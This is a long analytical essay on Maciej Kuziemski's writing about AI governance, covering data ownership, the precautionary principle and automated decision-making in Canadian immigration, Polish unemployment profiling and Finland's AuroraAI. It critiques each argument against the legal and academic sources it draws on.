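# Maciej Kuziemski on precautionary regulation and the politics of European AI governance

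## Kuziemski's career and his 2017 essay on democratizing AI

Maciej Kuziemski is a Polish policy researcher and adviser who has written since 2017 on who should control artificial intelligence (AI) and on what grounds. He has published little on the subject, mainly three opinion essays for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world, and a 2020 journal article with Gianluca Misuraca on governments' use of algorithms. His work is of interest because he called for precaution and democratic control of AI years before the European Union had a law on the subject, while moving between universities and advisory posts in Polish, British and EU institutions.

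### Career

Kuziemski earned a bachelor's degree in politics at the University of Warsaw and a master's in public policy at Oxford. Before he wrote about AI, he co-founded the Coalition for Polish Innovations, a policy network, and managed democracy assistance programs in Burma. In July 2016 the Green European Journal published his interview with Jan Zielonka, who argued that the European Union had come to inhibit integration. Aspen Institute Central Europe's profile *Maciej Kuziemski*, last edited in August 2018, also lists undated advisory roles in the Chancellery of the Prime Minister of Poland, the European Parliament and the UK Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The UK department was created in July 2016, so that role must date from between then and August 2018.

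The Bangkok Post, which reprinted his first AI essay in 2017, identified him in the byline as a public policy scholar at Oxford. That September he went to Florence for a year at the European University Institute, a graduate university that EU member states run. According to the institute's *Policy Leader Fellows 2017-2018*, his project there concerned the policies and institutions that would support "beneficial AI". During the fellowship he published his second essay, on the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it.

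By August 2018 he was a doctoral researcher at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex, and he spent 2018–19 at the Harvard Kennedy School on a Fulbright-Schuman fellowship. *Past Fellows*, by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, lists his doctoral topic as "sociotechnical imaginaries of algorithms" and their influence on public bodies in the United States and Britain. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of the future that a technology is supposed to bring about. Research on this topic examines what officials hope an algorithm will do for them and how that hope shapes what they buy and build.

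The Berkman Klein Center (2019), Harvard's institute for research on the internet and society, then named him an incoming affiliate for 2019–20. Unlike fellows, who worked mainly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, affiliates took part from institutions elsewhere. He returned as an affiliate in 2020–21, according to an announcement that Western Sydney University reprinted. Project Syndicate's author page *Maciej Kuziemski* describes him as a data program adviser at the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes discussions of international affairs.

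He has since stopped working mainly on AI policy. According to Humanity in Action's profile *Maciej Kuziemski*, by November 2022 he was managing director of Philanthropy for Impact, a Central European initiative that encourages wealthy people to donate in support of democratic resilience. He still held the post in October 2024, when Aspen Institute Central Europe last updated its biography, and he also sat on an expert group on technology and democracy at the Stefan Batory Foundation in Poland. Both biographies list his Warsaw and Oxford degrees but no doctorate, so it is unclear whether he finished the one at Sussex.

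### Machine learning and European law in 2017

Most of what people called AI in 2017 was machine learning. In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit them, rather than writing the rules directly as in a conventional program. A bank might feed in a hundred thousand past loans, each marked as repaid or not. The resulting model scores new applicants based on whatever combinations of income, age and address went along with default in the past. The score can be hard to explain because nobody wrote the rule behind it. Any prejudice in the old lending decisions may also carry over into the new ones.

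Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or recommend official or commercial decisions about people. It overlaps with machine learning, but either can occur without the other. For example, a housing office that ranks applicants with a fixed points formula is using automated decision-making without machine learning, while a phone that sorts holiday photos uses machine learning but makes no decisions about people.

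When Kuziemski's first essay appeared, the EU had no law specifically on AI. In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose liability rules for robots, but its resolution was not binding. The closest thing to a binding rule on AI was in data protection law. A 1995 directive gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, kept that right but applied only from May 2018. It left a wide gap, because the right does not apply when software makes a recommendation and an official genuinely decides. General laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product safety also covered AI. The EU's AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

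### The argument of the 2017 essay

Project Syndicate published Kuziemski's "Democratizing Artificial Intelligence" on May 2, 2017. In the text that Asia Times reprinted, he begins by writing that AI could either lift the world's poorest people out of poverty and repair broken institutions, or entrench injustice. He writes that the outcome depends on how people manage the change, and that they have managed earlier technological revolutions badly.

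His main example is the internet, which created opportunities for ordinary people but larger ones for the rich and powerful. He cites research from the London School of Economics which found that educated people on high incomes gained most from being online, and adds that multinational companies used the internet to grow enormously while escaping accountability.

The essay treats two separate problems as one, that poorer users get less out of the internet and that a few suppliers grow too powerful. Schooling and cheaper access may help with the first, but competition law or tax is more likely to remedy the second. He also oversimplifies the history. Income inequality in the United States and Britain had already risen sharply in the 1980s, before the public had the web, so the internet can't be the whole cause. His example does support the weaker claim that a technology open to everyone will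 not spread its gains evenly by itself, which is enough for his purpose.

He then warns against confident forecasts. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine"; the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. (Kuziemski writes that Szilard patented the reactor soon afterwards, but Szilard's 1934 patent application was for the chain reaction. He and Enrico Fermi applied for a reactor patent in 1944.) Kuziemski argues that people misjudge new technology in two opposite ways. Some treat each breakthrough as unlike anything before it and best left alone, a view he attributes to Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. Others rely too heavily on historical analogy, and he cites the technology critic Evgeny Morozov as an example.

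Kuziemski wants a position in between, with a vocabulary that different disciplines can share, but his own language is closer to Schmidt's side. He writes that AI will permanently alter every industry and change "the boundaries and meaning of being human", which is hard to reconcile with the view that past technologies are a good guide to AI.

His institutional proposal takes up a single sentence. He welcomes two new initiatives, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016, and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a philanthropic initiative launched in January 2017, but writes that both lack "the necessary government involvement". This was accurate for the Partnership and remained so in 2023. That year *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, described it as a coalition of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations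 that had arranged some non-binding agreements on generative AI.

But Kuziemski doesn't say what governments should do once they are involved, and that choice greatly affects how much influence they have. A ministry that joins a voluntary partnership is one voice among many, and any company that dislikes the outcome can leave, whereas a legislature can pass binding rules without being invited to take part.

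Kuziemski wants government involvement to help answer large questions, above all whether it is the pursuit of efficiency or doubt and imperfection that makes humans human. He argues that societies need answers before they can decide which values to protect and how to rewrite their social contracts. This sets the bar too high. Parliaments regulate medicine and employment without agreeing on human nature, and if they had to settle that first, they would never regulate AI. The precautionary approach he took up a year later doesn't require such agreement.

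He turns to data only near the end. He argues that progress in AI depends on large collections of data about what people do online and offline, so empowering everyone requires that individuals, not major companies, "own the data they create".

### Would owning data help?

The essay does not explain what ownership would consist of. In law, an owner can ordinarily keep others from using a thing and can sell it. European data protection law works differently. Under the GDPR, a person can obtain a copy of the data a company holds about her, correct mistakes, take some of it to a competing service, object to certain uses and, in some circumstances, demand deletion. She holds these rights against whoever has the data, and she cannot sell them. If she consents to a use, she can withdraw consent later.

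A person who owned her data outright could refuse everyone access to it, whereas the GDPR lets companies process some data without consent, for instance to carry out a contract. Once she sold the data, however, it would belong to the buyer, and she would be worse off than under the GDPR. If a woman short of money sold five years of her location history under ordinary property rules, she would have no say over what the buyer later inferred about her health or religion, unless she had written limits into the contract. The poor, whom Kuziemski most wanted to help, would have the most reason to sell, and the most likely buyers would be the major companies he wanted to stop from owning the data. A full property right could therefore lead, with the sellers' consent, to the concentration he objected to.

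He may have used "own" loosely to mean "control". If so, the EU had already legislated for much of what he asked for. It had adopted the GDPR before he wrote, and the regulation took effect a year later, but large companies kept amassing data under it.

A piece of data can also come from or describe more than one person. The passenger, the driver and the company all help to create the record of a taxi ride booked by phone. An email has a sender and a recipient, and one person's genome reveals a good deal about her siblings. Control rights can accommodate this because several people can each have some claim over the same record, but property works best with one identifiable owner. The Commission ran into a similar problem with non-personal data generated by machines. In January 2017 it suggested a "data producer's right" over such data, but later dropped the idea. The EU's Data Act of 2023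 instead gives users of connected devices a right to access and share the data.

Even a clear property right in personal data would be worth little to one person. A model trained on ten million people's records behaves almost identically if one of them withdraws, so the company can do without any single seller. Someone who refuses to sell may lose the service her friends all use, and a model built on other people's records can still be used to guess things about her from her age, address and job.

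The payments would also be small. Facebook earned a profit of about $16 billion in 2017 and had about 2.1 billion monthly users at the end of the year. If it had given its users the entire profit, each would have received about $7.50. Users in rich countries brought in several times as much as the average user, so paying people in proportion to their value would have favoured those users, even though the plan was meant to reduce inequality.

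People could bargain together, as workers do in a union, and a body able to withdraw a million records at once would have some leverage. But that leverage would come from being organised, and members might do as well with control rights that they exercise jointly.

### What "democratizing" means

The word "democratizing" appears only in the essay's title. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word. AI companies often mean wider use, so that anyone can work with the tools. Some mean wider participation in development, for example by releasing models for others to modify. The third meaning is sharing profits, and the fourth is governance, which means giving the people AI affects an influence over decisions about how it is built, used and shared.

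Kuziemski shows little interest in widening the use of AI or opening up its development. His concern about the internet is who gained from it, and Project Syndicate summarises his essay as a search for a technological revolution that "benefits all". This aim is closest to sharing profits, which he would do through data ownership. His call for government involvement fits under democratizing governance, at least where governments answer to voters.

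Seger and colleagues put governance first. They argue that spreading AI's use, development or profits is good only if the people affected would want it, and that a democratic process is the way to find out. Such a process also confers legitimacy, making decisions acceptable to the people they bind. On this view, Kuziemski's two proposals conflict. Owning her records lets a person sell or withhold them, but gives her no say in whether the police in her city use face recognition trained on the photographs of strangers who agreed to sell. And if voters decided to pool medical records for research, any owner who refused could obstruct them. An elected government can address both matters. In his next essay, Kuziemski pursued the public side of the argument, namely what authorities should do about a technology they do not yet understand.

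## The 2018 case for applying the precautionary principle to AI

In May 2018, a year after his essay on democratizing AI, Kuziemski argued that governments should act on AI before they have good evidence of its effects. Project Syndicate distributed the new essay as "A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence". China Daily printed it on May 8 as *We need a precautionary approach to AI* (2018), and the Gulf Times also carried it. He had asked for government involvement in 2017 without saying what governments should do, and he now proposed that they follow the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law.

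### The argument

Kuziemski's reasoning amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have no evidence about AI's effects that is good enough to base policy on.
2. The stakes are high, people disagree about values, and decisions about AI are urgent.
3. Under those conditions, policy cannot wait for science to catch up.
4. The precautionary principle has a track record as a guide to acting under those conditions.

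Therefore, the precautionary principle should guide AI policy.

He supports the first premise by dividing AI scholars into two camps. "Singularitarians" hold that AI threatens humanity's existence but that its benefits outweigh the costs, which he writes they have failed to prove. "Presentists" study fairness, accountability, transparency and the effects of automation on work. He challenges them by citing MIT Technology Review's comparison of 19 major studies, in which forecasts of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He concludes that neither camp has a "serviceable truth".

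That phrase comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who directs the Harvard program he joined later that year. Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, defines it as knowledge that passes scientific tests and supports a reasoned decision, without sacrificing the people at risk to a demand for impossible certainty. For example, American regulators need "substantial evidence" to set a standard, but not certainty.

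By her definition, Kuziemski's first premise is too strong. The two job forecasts are for different years. The consultancy Gartner gave the low figure for 2020, and the futurist Thomas Frey gave the high one for 2030. Job forecasts are also a poor sample of what presentists had found. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A regulator could have acted on that measurement without knowing how many jobs AI would destroy.

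For the second and third premises he relies on the idea of post-normal science. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, use the term for problems where facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. "Normal" science, a term they take from the historian Thomas Kuhn, is routine puzzle-solving within an accepted theory. They rate problems by how uncertain they are and how much is at stake. When both are low, standard methods are enough. In the middle range, people rely on the judgement of professionals such as surgeons or engineers. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that neither approach works when uncertainty or stakes are high.

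AI fits the description well, but Funtowicz and Ravetz propose a different remedy from Kuziemski's. They want an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in a problem helps judge the quality of the evidence. In a dispute over software that assesses benefit claims, claimants and caseworkers would examine the data alongside statisticians. The premises give governments a reason to act under uncertainty and to consult widely, but precaution is only one possible response, and a government could also run small trials that it can easily reverse.

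Kuziemski gives three reasons for choosing precaution. He expects it to give weaker voices more influence in debates that corporate interests dominate. He also thinks it would let authorities shift responsibility to the creators of algorithms, for instance by requiring them to make automated decisions explainable. Finally, precaution would require companies and governments to consider several options, which would raise neglected issues such as AI's environmental impact.

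### Weak and strong precaution

Kuziemski cites two legal sources. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) concerns threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. In such cases, it says, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Kuziemski's paraphrase omits both of those limits and adds human health. (He also calls the text a convention, but it is a declaration and does not bind states.)

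His other source is a founding treaty of the EU. Article 191 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2012) bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. Under the same article, the EU must take account of scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of action and inaction. Neither source mentions discrimination or unemployment, so applying the principle to those harms requires an argument that Kuziemski doesn't supply.

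Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the principle. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, classes the Rio text as weak and calls this version a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm. The strong version calls for regulation even where the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. It often puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, who must show that the technology is safe before a decision is made.

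The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Kuziemski doesn't mention it, but his three reasons match its clauses much better than they match Principle 15.

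| Kuziemski's reason | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker voices gain influence | Principle 10, on public participation | The process must be democratic and include affected parties |
| Responsibility shifts to the makers of algorithms | No rule on the burden of proof | The proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Neglected issues surface | Principle 17, on environmental impact assessment | Decision-makers must examine all alternatives, including no action |

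So Kuziemski cites the weak version of the precautionary principle, but his second reason needs the strong one. Accepting the weak version did not commit governments to the strong version. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reported that most experts agree the principle does not call for a reversed burden of proof.

Neither version by itself requires inclusion. A ministry could apply Principle 15 in private, and a company could prove its product safe to a panel of experts without consulting anyone else. The Wingspread participants added public involvement as a separate requirement, and the Rio Declaration covers it in a separate principle.

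A demand for explainability doesn't follow from the precautionary principle either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. A formula that deducts ten points for every year out of work is easy to explain but would still put many mothers at a disadvantage. The demand fits better with a version of the principle that Sunstein describes in passing, which requires anyone who exposes people to a possible risk to disclose relevant information to them.

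### A hiring program under both versions

Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications, half of them from women, and wants software to choose 1,000 people to interview. The vendor has trained the program on the company's past hires. In a trial it picks 600 men and 400 women. The gap may come from old prejudice in the training data or from real differences in experience, and nobody yet knows which.

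Under the weak version, a regulator may step in without proof of discrimination. It could order an independent audit, or require the company to keep records or to have a recruiter review a sample of rejected applications. It would weigh the cost of these measures against the possible harm and could reasonably decide to do nothing. Until it acts, the company can keep using the program.

Under the strong version, the company cannot use the program until the vendor has shown it to be safe. As Sunstein points out, the effect of this rule depends on what the vendor has to show. No vendor could prove that its program will never treat anyone unfairly, and no other way of hiring people could meet that standard either. A more sensible test would be whether the program does better than the recruiters it replaces. The vendor could run it on old applications and compare its choices with theirs.

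There is a good practical argument for giving this job to the vendor, which has the program and knows how it was built. An unsuccessful applicant may not even know that software rejected her. Sunstein reports the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's view that the proponent of an activity is best placed to produce the information a decision needs, although Wiener also warns of overregulation.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

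Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the company's recruiters would choose 650 men and 350 women on their own, then 50 fewer women would get interviews without the program. A rule against any practice that might harm women would forbid both the program and the recruiters, leaving the company no permissible way to hire.

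People overlook this, he argues, because they fear losses more than they value equal gains and worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. They see the damage a new program might do but not the damage the present system does every year. He accepts that small probabilities can justify action, and writes that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention.

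One reply is to apply the principle consistently. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. A rule for scientifically plausible catastrophes could justify holding back a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, unless the delay itself threatened a catastrophe. Steel's test is less helpful for the hiring program, because using it and blocking it could cause harms similar in kind and size.

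For everyday systems, the better reply is that a burden of proof need not be a ban. If the vendor has to compare its program with the recruiters, the regulator learns about the 350 women as well as the 400, and can approve the program. This is close to the wide view of risks that Sunstein recommends. Women still lose interviews while the vendor runs its test, but the regulator can limit that loss by setting a deadline.

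### The cost to innovation

Other critics accept that precaution gives guidance but think the guidance is bad. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that it treats innovations as guilty until proven innocent. His main argument is that engineers improve products by finding out how they fail, so a rule that holds a product back until it is safe also keeps them from learning how to make it safer. Such rules can also miss real dangers, because only experience reveals some of them. He would allow most uses of AI by default and deal with harm afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

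The Center for Data Innovation shares this view. Its parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), released a report in 2019 on ten ways precaution undermines progress in AI. In its announcement, ITIF (2019) complained that some policies focused too much on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, gives examples of what society might forgo, such as AI's help in developing vaccines and modelling how proteins fold. The argument continues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, which cites Thierer to support the view that lawmakers often legislate without enough justification.

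The objection is persuasive where failures are visible and reversible. If a photo-sorting program makes a mistake, the user notices and the company fixes it. Learning from mistakes works much less well in hiring, where rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected, so they are unlikely to sue and the vendor is unlikely to hear of the error. It doesn't work at all if the first failure is a catastrophe. Thierer concedes much of this. He accepts precaution for autonomous weapons and thinks some police profiling algorithms may already meet his test for strict controls. So he and Kuziemski disagree partly about which uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify precaution.

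The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), a reprint of another Project Syndicate essay, recommends a middle course of running more small-scale experiments and making AI adoption easier to reverse. A company could try the hiring program in one department for six months, with recruiters checking every rejection. It would learn from the program's mistakes, as Thierer wants, while putting few people at risk.

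Bronwyn Howell raised a newer difficulty in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that risk-management rules in the precautionary tradition, including those in the EU's AI Act, suit older "big data" systems but not generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT. She prefers rules for specific applications. A burden of proof is harder to meet for a general model. The vendor of a hiring program can test it on hiring, but the developer of a general model cannot list everything people will do with it, let alone prove each use safe.

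But rules for applications alone would leave a gap. A recruitment firm that builds its product on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. And some dangers, such as helping people break into computers, come from the model's abilities rather than from a particular product. Developers can test for these dangers before release, even though they cannot foresee every use.

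### Proportionate precaution

Much of this dispute concerns a stricter rule than the one the EU had adopted. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says that precautionary measures should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Authorities should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review each measure as the science develops. A measure can be as mild as funding research or informing the public, and sometimes doing nothing is the right decision. Sunstein called the document "generally quite sensible", though he disliked its preference for health over economic considerations.

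The guidance also supports Kuziemski's hope for inclusion better than Principle 15 does, because under it authorities should involve all interested parties as early as possible. It only partly supports him on the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For other products, the Commission would shift the burden to producers case by case but rejects doing so as a general rule. A regulator could therefore place the burden on the hiring vendor, but it would need a reason to single out hiring software.

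Kuziemski's first premise, that facts are "scarce or non-existent", creates a further problem. The Commission allows precaution only after someone has identified a potential harm and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can. If facts really were non-existent, the EU's version of the principle would not apply. His case would have been stronger if he had relied on findings like those of Buolamwini and Gebru, which identified a harm and left its extent uncertain.

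### Later evidence and proposals

Kuziemski's premise that evidence was lacking still had support in 2025. That year, Ethics Unwrapped listed mass unemployment and the end of civilisation among AI's possible harms, and said experts disagreed too much for anyone to be certain of the facts. It doubted that anyone knew enough to trigger the precautionary principle, and thought the principle would not make weighing risks and benefits any more certain.

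Researchers can examine some of AI's risks separately, although that judgement covers them all together. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Such a test can identify a hazard, as the Commission's guidance requires, even if it remains uncertain how often attackers would succeed against real defences. Job losses are harder to assess this way because they depend on how employers use a model as well as on its abilities.

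Others have since turned precaution into specific proposals for AI developers. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the essay in the Oman Observer, the signatories were following the precautionary principle, but there was no discernible pause.

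A law would bind the laboratories without their consent. In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. The regime would resemble the EU's treatment of medicines if the body refused a licence to any developer who could not show that its model was safe. The vendor of the hiring program would have to meet this requirement only if the law counted hiring as a high-risk use.

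## The 2020 study of automated decisions in Canada, Poland and Finland

In his first two essays, Kuziemski wanted governments to control AI made by companies. In 2020 he turned to governments' own use of AI in a paper with Gianluca Misuraca, then at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *AI governance in the public sector*, published in the journal Telecommunications Policy, examines automated decision-making in Canadian immigration control and Polish employment services, and Finnish plans for personalised digital services.

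### The double bind

Kuziemski and Misuraca argue that governments face a "tragic double bind". They have a duty to protect citizens from harmful algorithms but are tempted to use algorithms themselves to become more efficient. For example, a labour ministry might regulate the software that private recruiters use while running its own software to decide who gets job training. Strict rules would protect jobseekers but might force the ministry to scrap its own system.

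Université Laval's *Les effets de l'IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, a French summary of the article, gives contact-tracing apps as another example. Governments gave up some privacy protection to manage the COVID-19 pandemic, and they might be tempted to keep the restrictions afterwards.

States have long had conflicts of interest like this. They enforce labour law while employing millions of people, and they inspect hospitals they also run. The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to different bodies, so a court or an independent inspector can overrule a ministry. Kuziemski and Misuraca think algorithms pose a harder problem than older government software. They argue that algorithms have "intrinsic properties" which create externalities (side effects on other people) not found in rule-based programming, where people write all the rules.

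The two researchers analysed documents and regulations and held semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. They spoke to civil servants, service managers, public entrepreneurs and academics, and sorted what they learned into goals, drivers, barriers and risks. These methods are much better for finding out what officials hoped to achieve than what happened to visa applicants and jobseekers, whose outcomes the researchers did not measure.

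### Canada: screening immigrants

Canada has used automated systems to support immigration decisions since 2015, according to *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*. In 2018 the immigration department introduced Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that gathers details from many temporary visa applications so an officer can review them together. The department also began using machine learning that year to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. Officers still made the final decisions.

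Kuziemski and Misuraca conclude that automation in this area helps determine which groups belong to the political community. But visa officers make that judgement with or without software. Showing that automation matters would require evidence that it changes who gets in or how carefully officers consider each case.

There is some inconclusive evidence of this. Chartier-Edwards, Blottiere and Roberge report in *AI statecraft heating‑up* that journalists, lawyers and others noticed an unusual spike in refusals of francophone Africans in Quebec in 2020–2021. The reasons given were standardised and sometimes "nonsensical", as one might expect if officers were processing applications in bulk. But systemic racism in the department was already well documented, so one can't tell from the spike alone how much Chinook contributed.

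Canada already had rules for such systems when the article appeared. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covered systems that departments built or bought after April 1, 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns it one of four impact levels. Safeguards grow stricter with each level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Chinook predates the directive's cut-off. The immigration department also maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions, although it affects how officers reach theirs.

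Outsiders have therefore done much of the scrutiny. In a Worldcrunch article, researchers who had examined government records and policies warned that automated immigration decisions could expose very vulnerable people to unjust or unlawful treatment. Courts can review individual refusals, but *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on Canadian immigration, argues that automation changes how the department reaches decisions and that this affects judicial review.

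### Poland: profiling the unemployed

The Polish labour ministry began work on its system in 2012, when registered unemployment was 13.4% and job centres had little help to offer. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received active support such as training or subsidised work. About 90% of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so the law gave clerks little guidance on whom to choose. Local governments ran the job centres, and the ministry could not give them direct orders on how to distribute support.

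The ministry responded with a questionnaire and a points formula, which job centres used from 2014 to 2019. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) used internal documents and interviews with 12 people involved in the reform to reconstruct how the system worked. The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software already held the answers to eight, including age, gender and education, and a clerk chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists while interviewing the jobseeker.

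Each answer or combination of answers earned 0 to 8 points, and more points meant poorer job prospects. The software totaled the points separately for how far a person was from finding work and how ready she was to take a job. It then multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the result with cut-offs to assign one of three profiles.

The ministry had decided in advance roughly how many people should get each profile. The table compares its targets with the actual shares reported in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas.

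| Profile | Help available | First target | Target from 2015 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, plus some other services if justified | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| II | The widest range, including training and subsidised work | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| III | Special programmes that hardly existed in practice | 20% | 15% | 33% |

Out of 1,000 unemployed people, 330 had almost no access to help, although the ministry had first aimed for 200. The ministry had set the formula using data from a pilot in 24 job centres, and the people in the pilot may not have been typical.

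The targets could change a person's access to training even if nothing about that person had changed. For example, a woman who scored 50 would lose access if the ministry lowered the cut-off for profile III from 52 to 48 to fill a quota. The ministry estimated in its documents that its later change to the proportions would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. It made the change without consulting parliament or the public.

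Some of the questions were also objectionable in themselves. One asked what jobseekers would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry counted willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, even though the Labour Code requires a written contract. Another asked for a person's main reason for registering. Every unemployed person was entitled to the free health insurance that came with registration, but giving it as the main reason counted as a sign of lower employability.

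Clerks had the final say on each profile, but they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* gives a figure of under 1%. One likely reason for the low rate is that clerks had to justify a correction but not an acceptance.

The low correction rate makes the computer seem more powerful than it was, because clerks also entered most of the answers, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. In an official evaluation that Niklas cites in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work.

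The ministry kept the formula secret, arguing that jobseekers would otherwise manipulate their results. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the formula after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. Activists also persuaded the national Human Rights Commissioner to take the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system was unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, listed the personal data it used. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

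Kuziemski and Misuraca describe the Polish system as sorting citizens into good and bad investments. This describes the rationing well, but the ministry, unlike an investor, did not estimate the return. It did no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work, so it had no evidence that those in profile III would benefit less from training.

### Was the Polish system AI?

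The Polish system did not learn from data. Ministry officials and job-centre staff settled the questions and initial scores through discussion, and a statistician later adjusted the formula to produce the chosen proportions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that Kuziemski and Misuraca mistook a simple rule-based system for AI, and they blame the ministry's secrecy for this kind of confusion. But the mistake was avoidable, because Niklas had publicly described the points system in January 2018.

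The article's terminology made the mistake easier to make. According to Université Laval, Kuziemski and Misuraca use "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making" as synonyms. They also adopt the Commission's broad definition of AI, which covers systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to reach a goal.

The mistake undermines their claim that AI creates side effects which rule-based programs lack. The Polish formula was secret, oversimplified people's circumstances and cut many of them off from help, all without machine learning. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* names two other scandals, which show that software can do serious harm with or without machine learning. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used simple arithmetic, averaging people's annual income over the year, and wrongly demanded repayments from more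 than 400,000 of them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority did use a model that learned from past cases.

Machine learning adds difficulties of its own, but the Polish case is the wrong one to illustrate them. Once Panoptykon had the formula, anyone could see that a particular answer lowered a jobseeker's score. A learned model is harder to interpret, and officials can't update it for a new law by rewriting one rule.

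### Finland: a digital guardian

Finland's AuroraAI was still mostly a plan when Kuziemski and Misuraca studied it. It began in a 2017 government report as an assistant for citizens, rather like Apple's Siri. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Finland*, describe how it grew into a programme to recommend public and private services around "life events" such as retirement, losing a job or moving to a new city to study. Its promoters compared it to a nanny or "a good guardian".

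AuroraAI would have needed to combine data from different parts of the public sector to work as intended, so Kuziemski and Misuraca warned that it could turn public services into a means of centralising sensitive information. The concern was reasonable, but the government's own AI programme reported that existing rules already made it very hard to reuse and combine personal data. The programme proposed trials with volunteers instead.

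Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi argue that a system that recommends services can influence which benefits people claim even if it never refuses anyone, and that someone has to decide whether it should maximise well-being or minimise cost. It might also make unwelcome offers, such as divorce services for a couple who fit a statistical pattern. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi found almost no public debate about these choices.

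The programme ran until the end of 2022. In *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) studied its ethics and how its organisers developed it with others. Their evaluation was not independent, because the team included staff from the Ministry of Finance, which led the programme. Finland has since tightened its general rules on automated decisions. A law in force since May 2023 lets authorities fully automate a decision only under rules that people have written in advance. Finnish lawmakers thus distinguished between learned and rule-based systems, as Kuziemski and Misuraca had, but that distinction alone would not have ruled out a formula like Poland's.

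### Does automation increase state control?

Kuziemski and Misuraca conclude from the three cases that even a minor use of AI in the public sector can become an instrument for controlling citizens. They add that adopting AI tends to increase control over physical space, vital resources and information. One good example is enough to establish the first claim, and Poland provides it if the points formula counts as AI. Three hand-picked cases can't establish the general tendency described in the second. All three cases concern areas where the state already had great power over people, and in Finland the feared control had not yet materialised.

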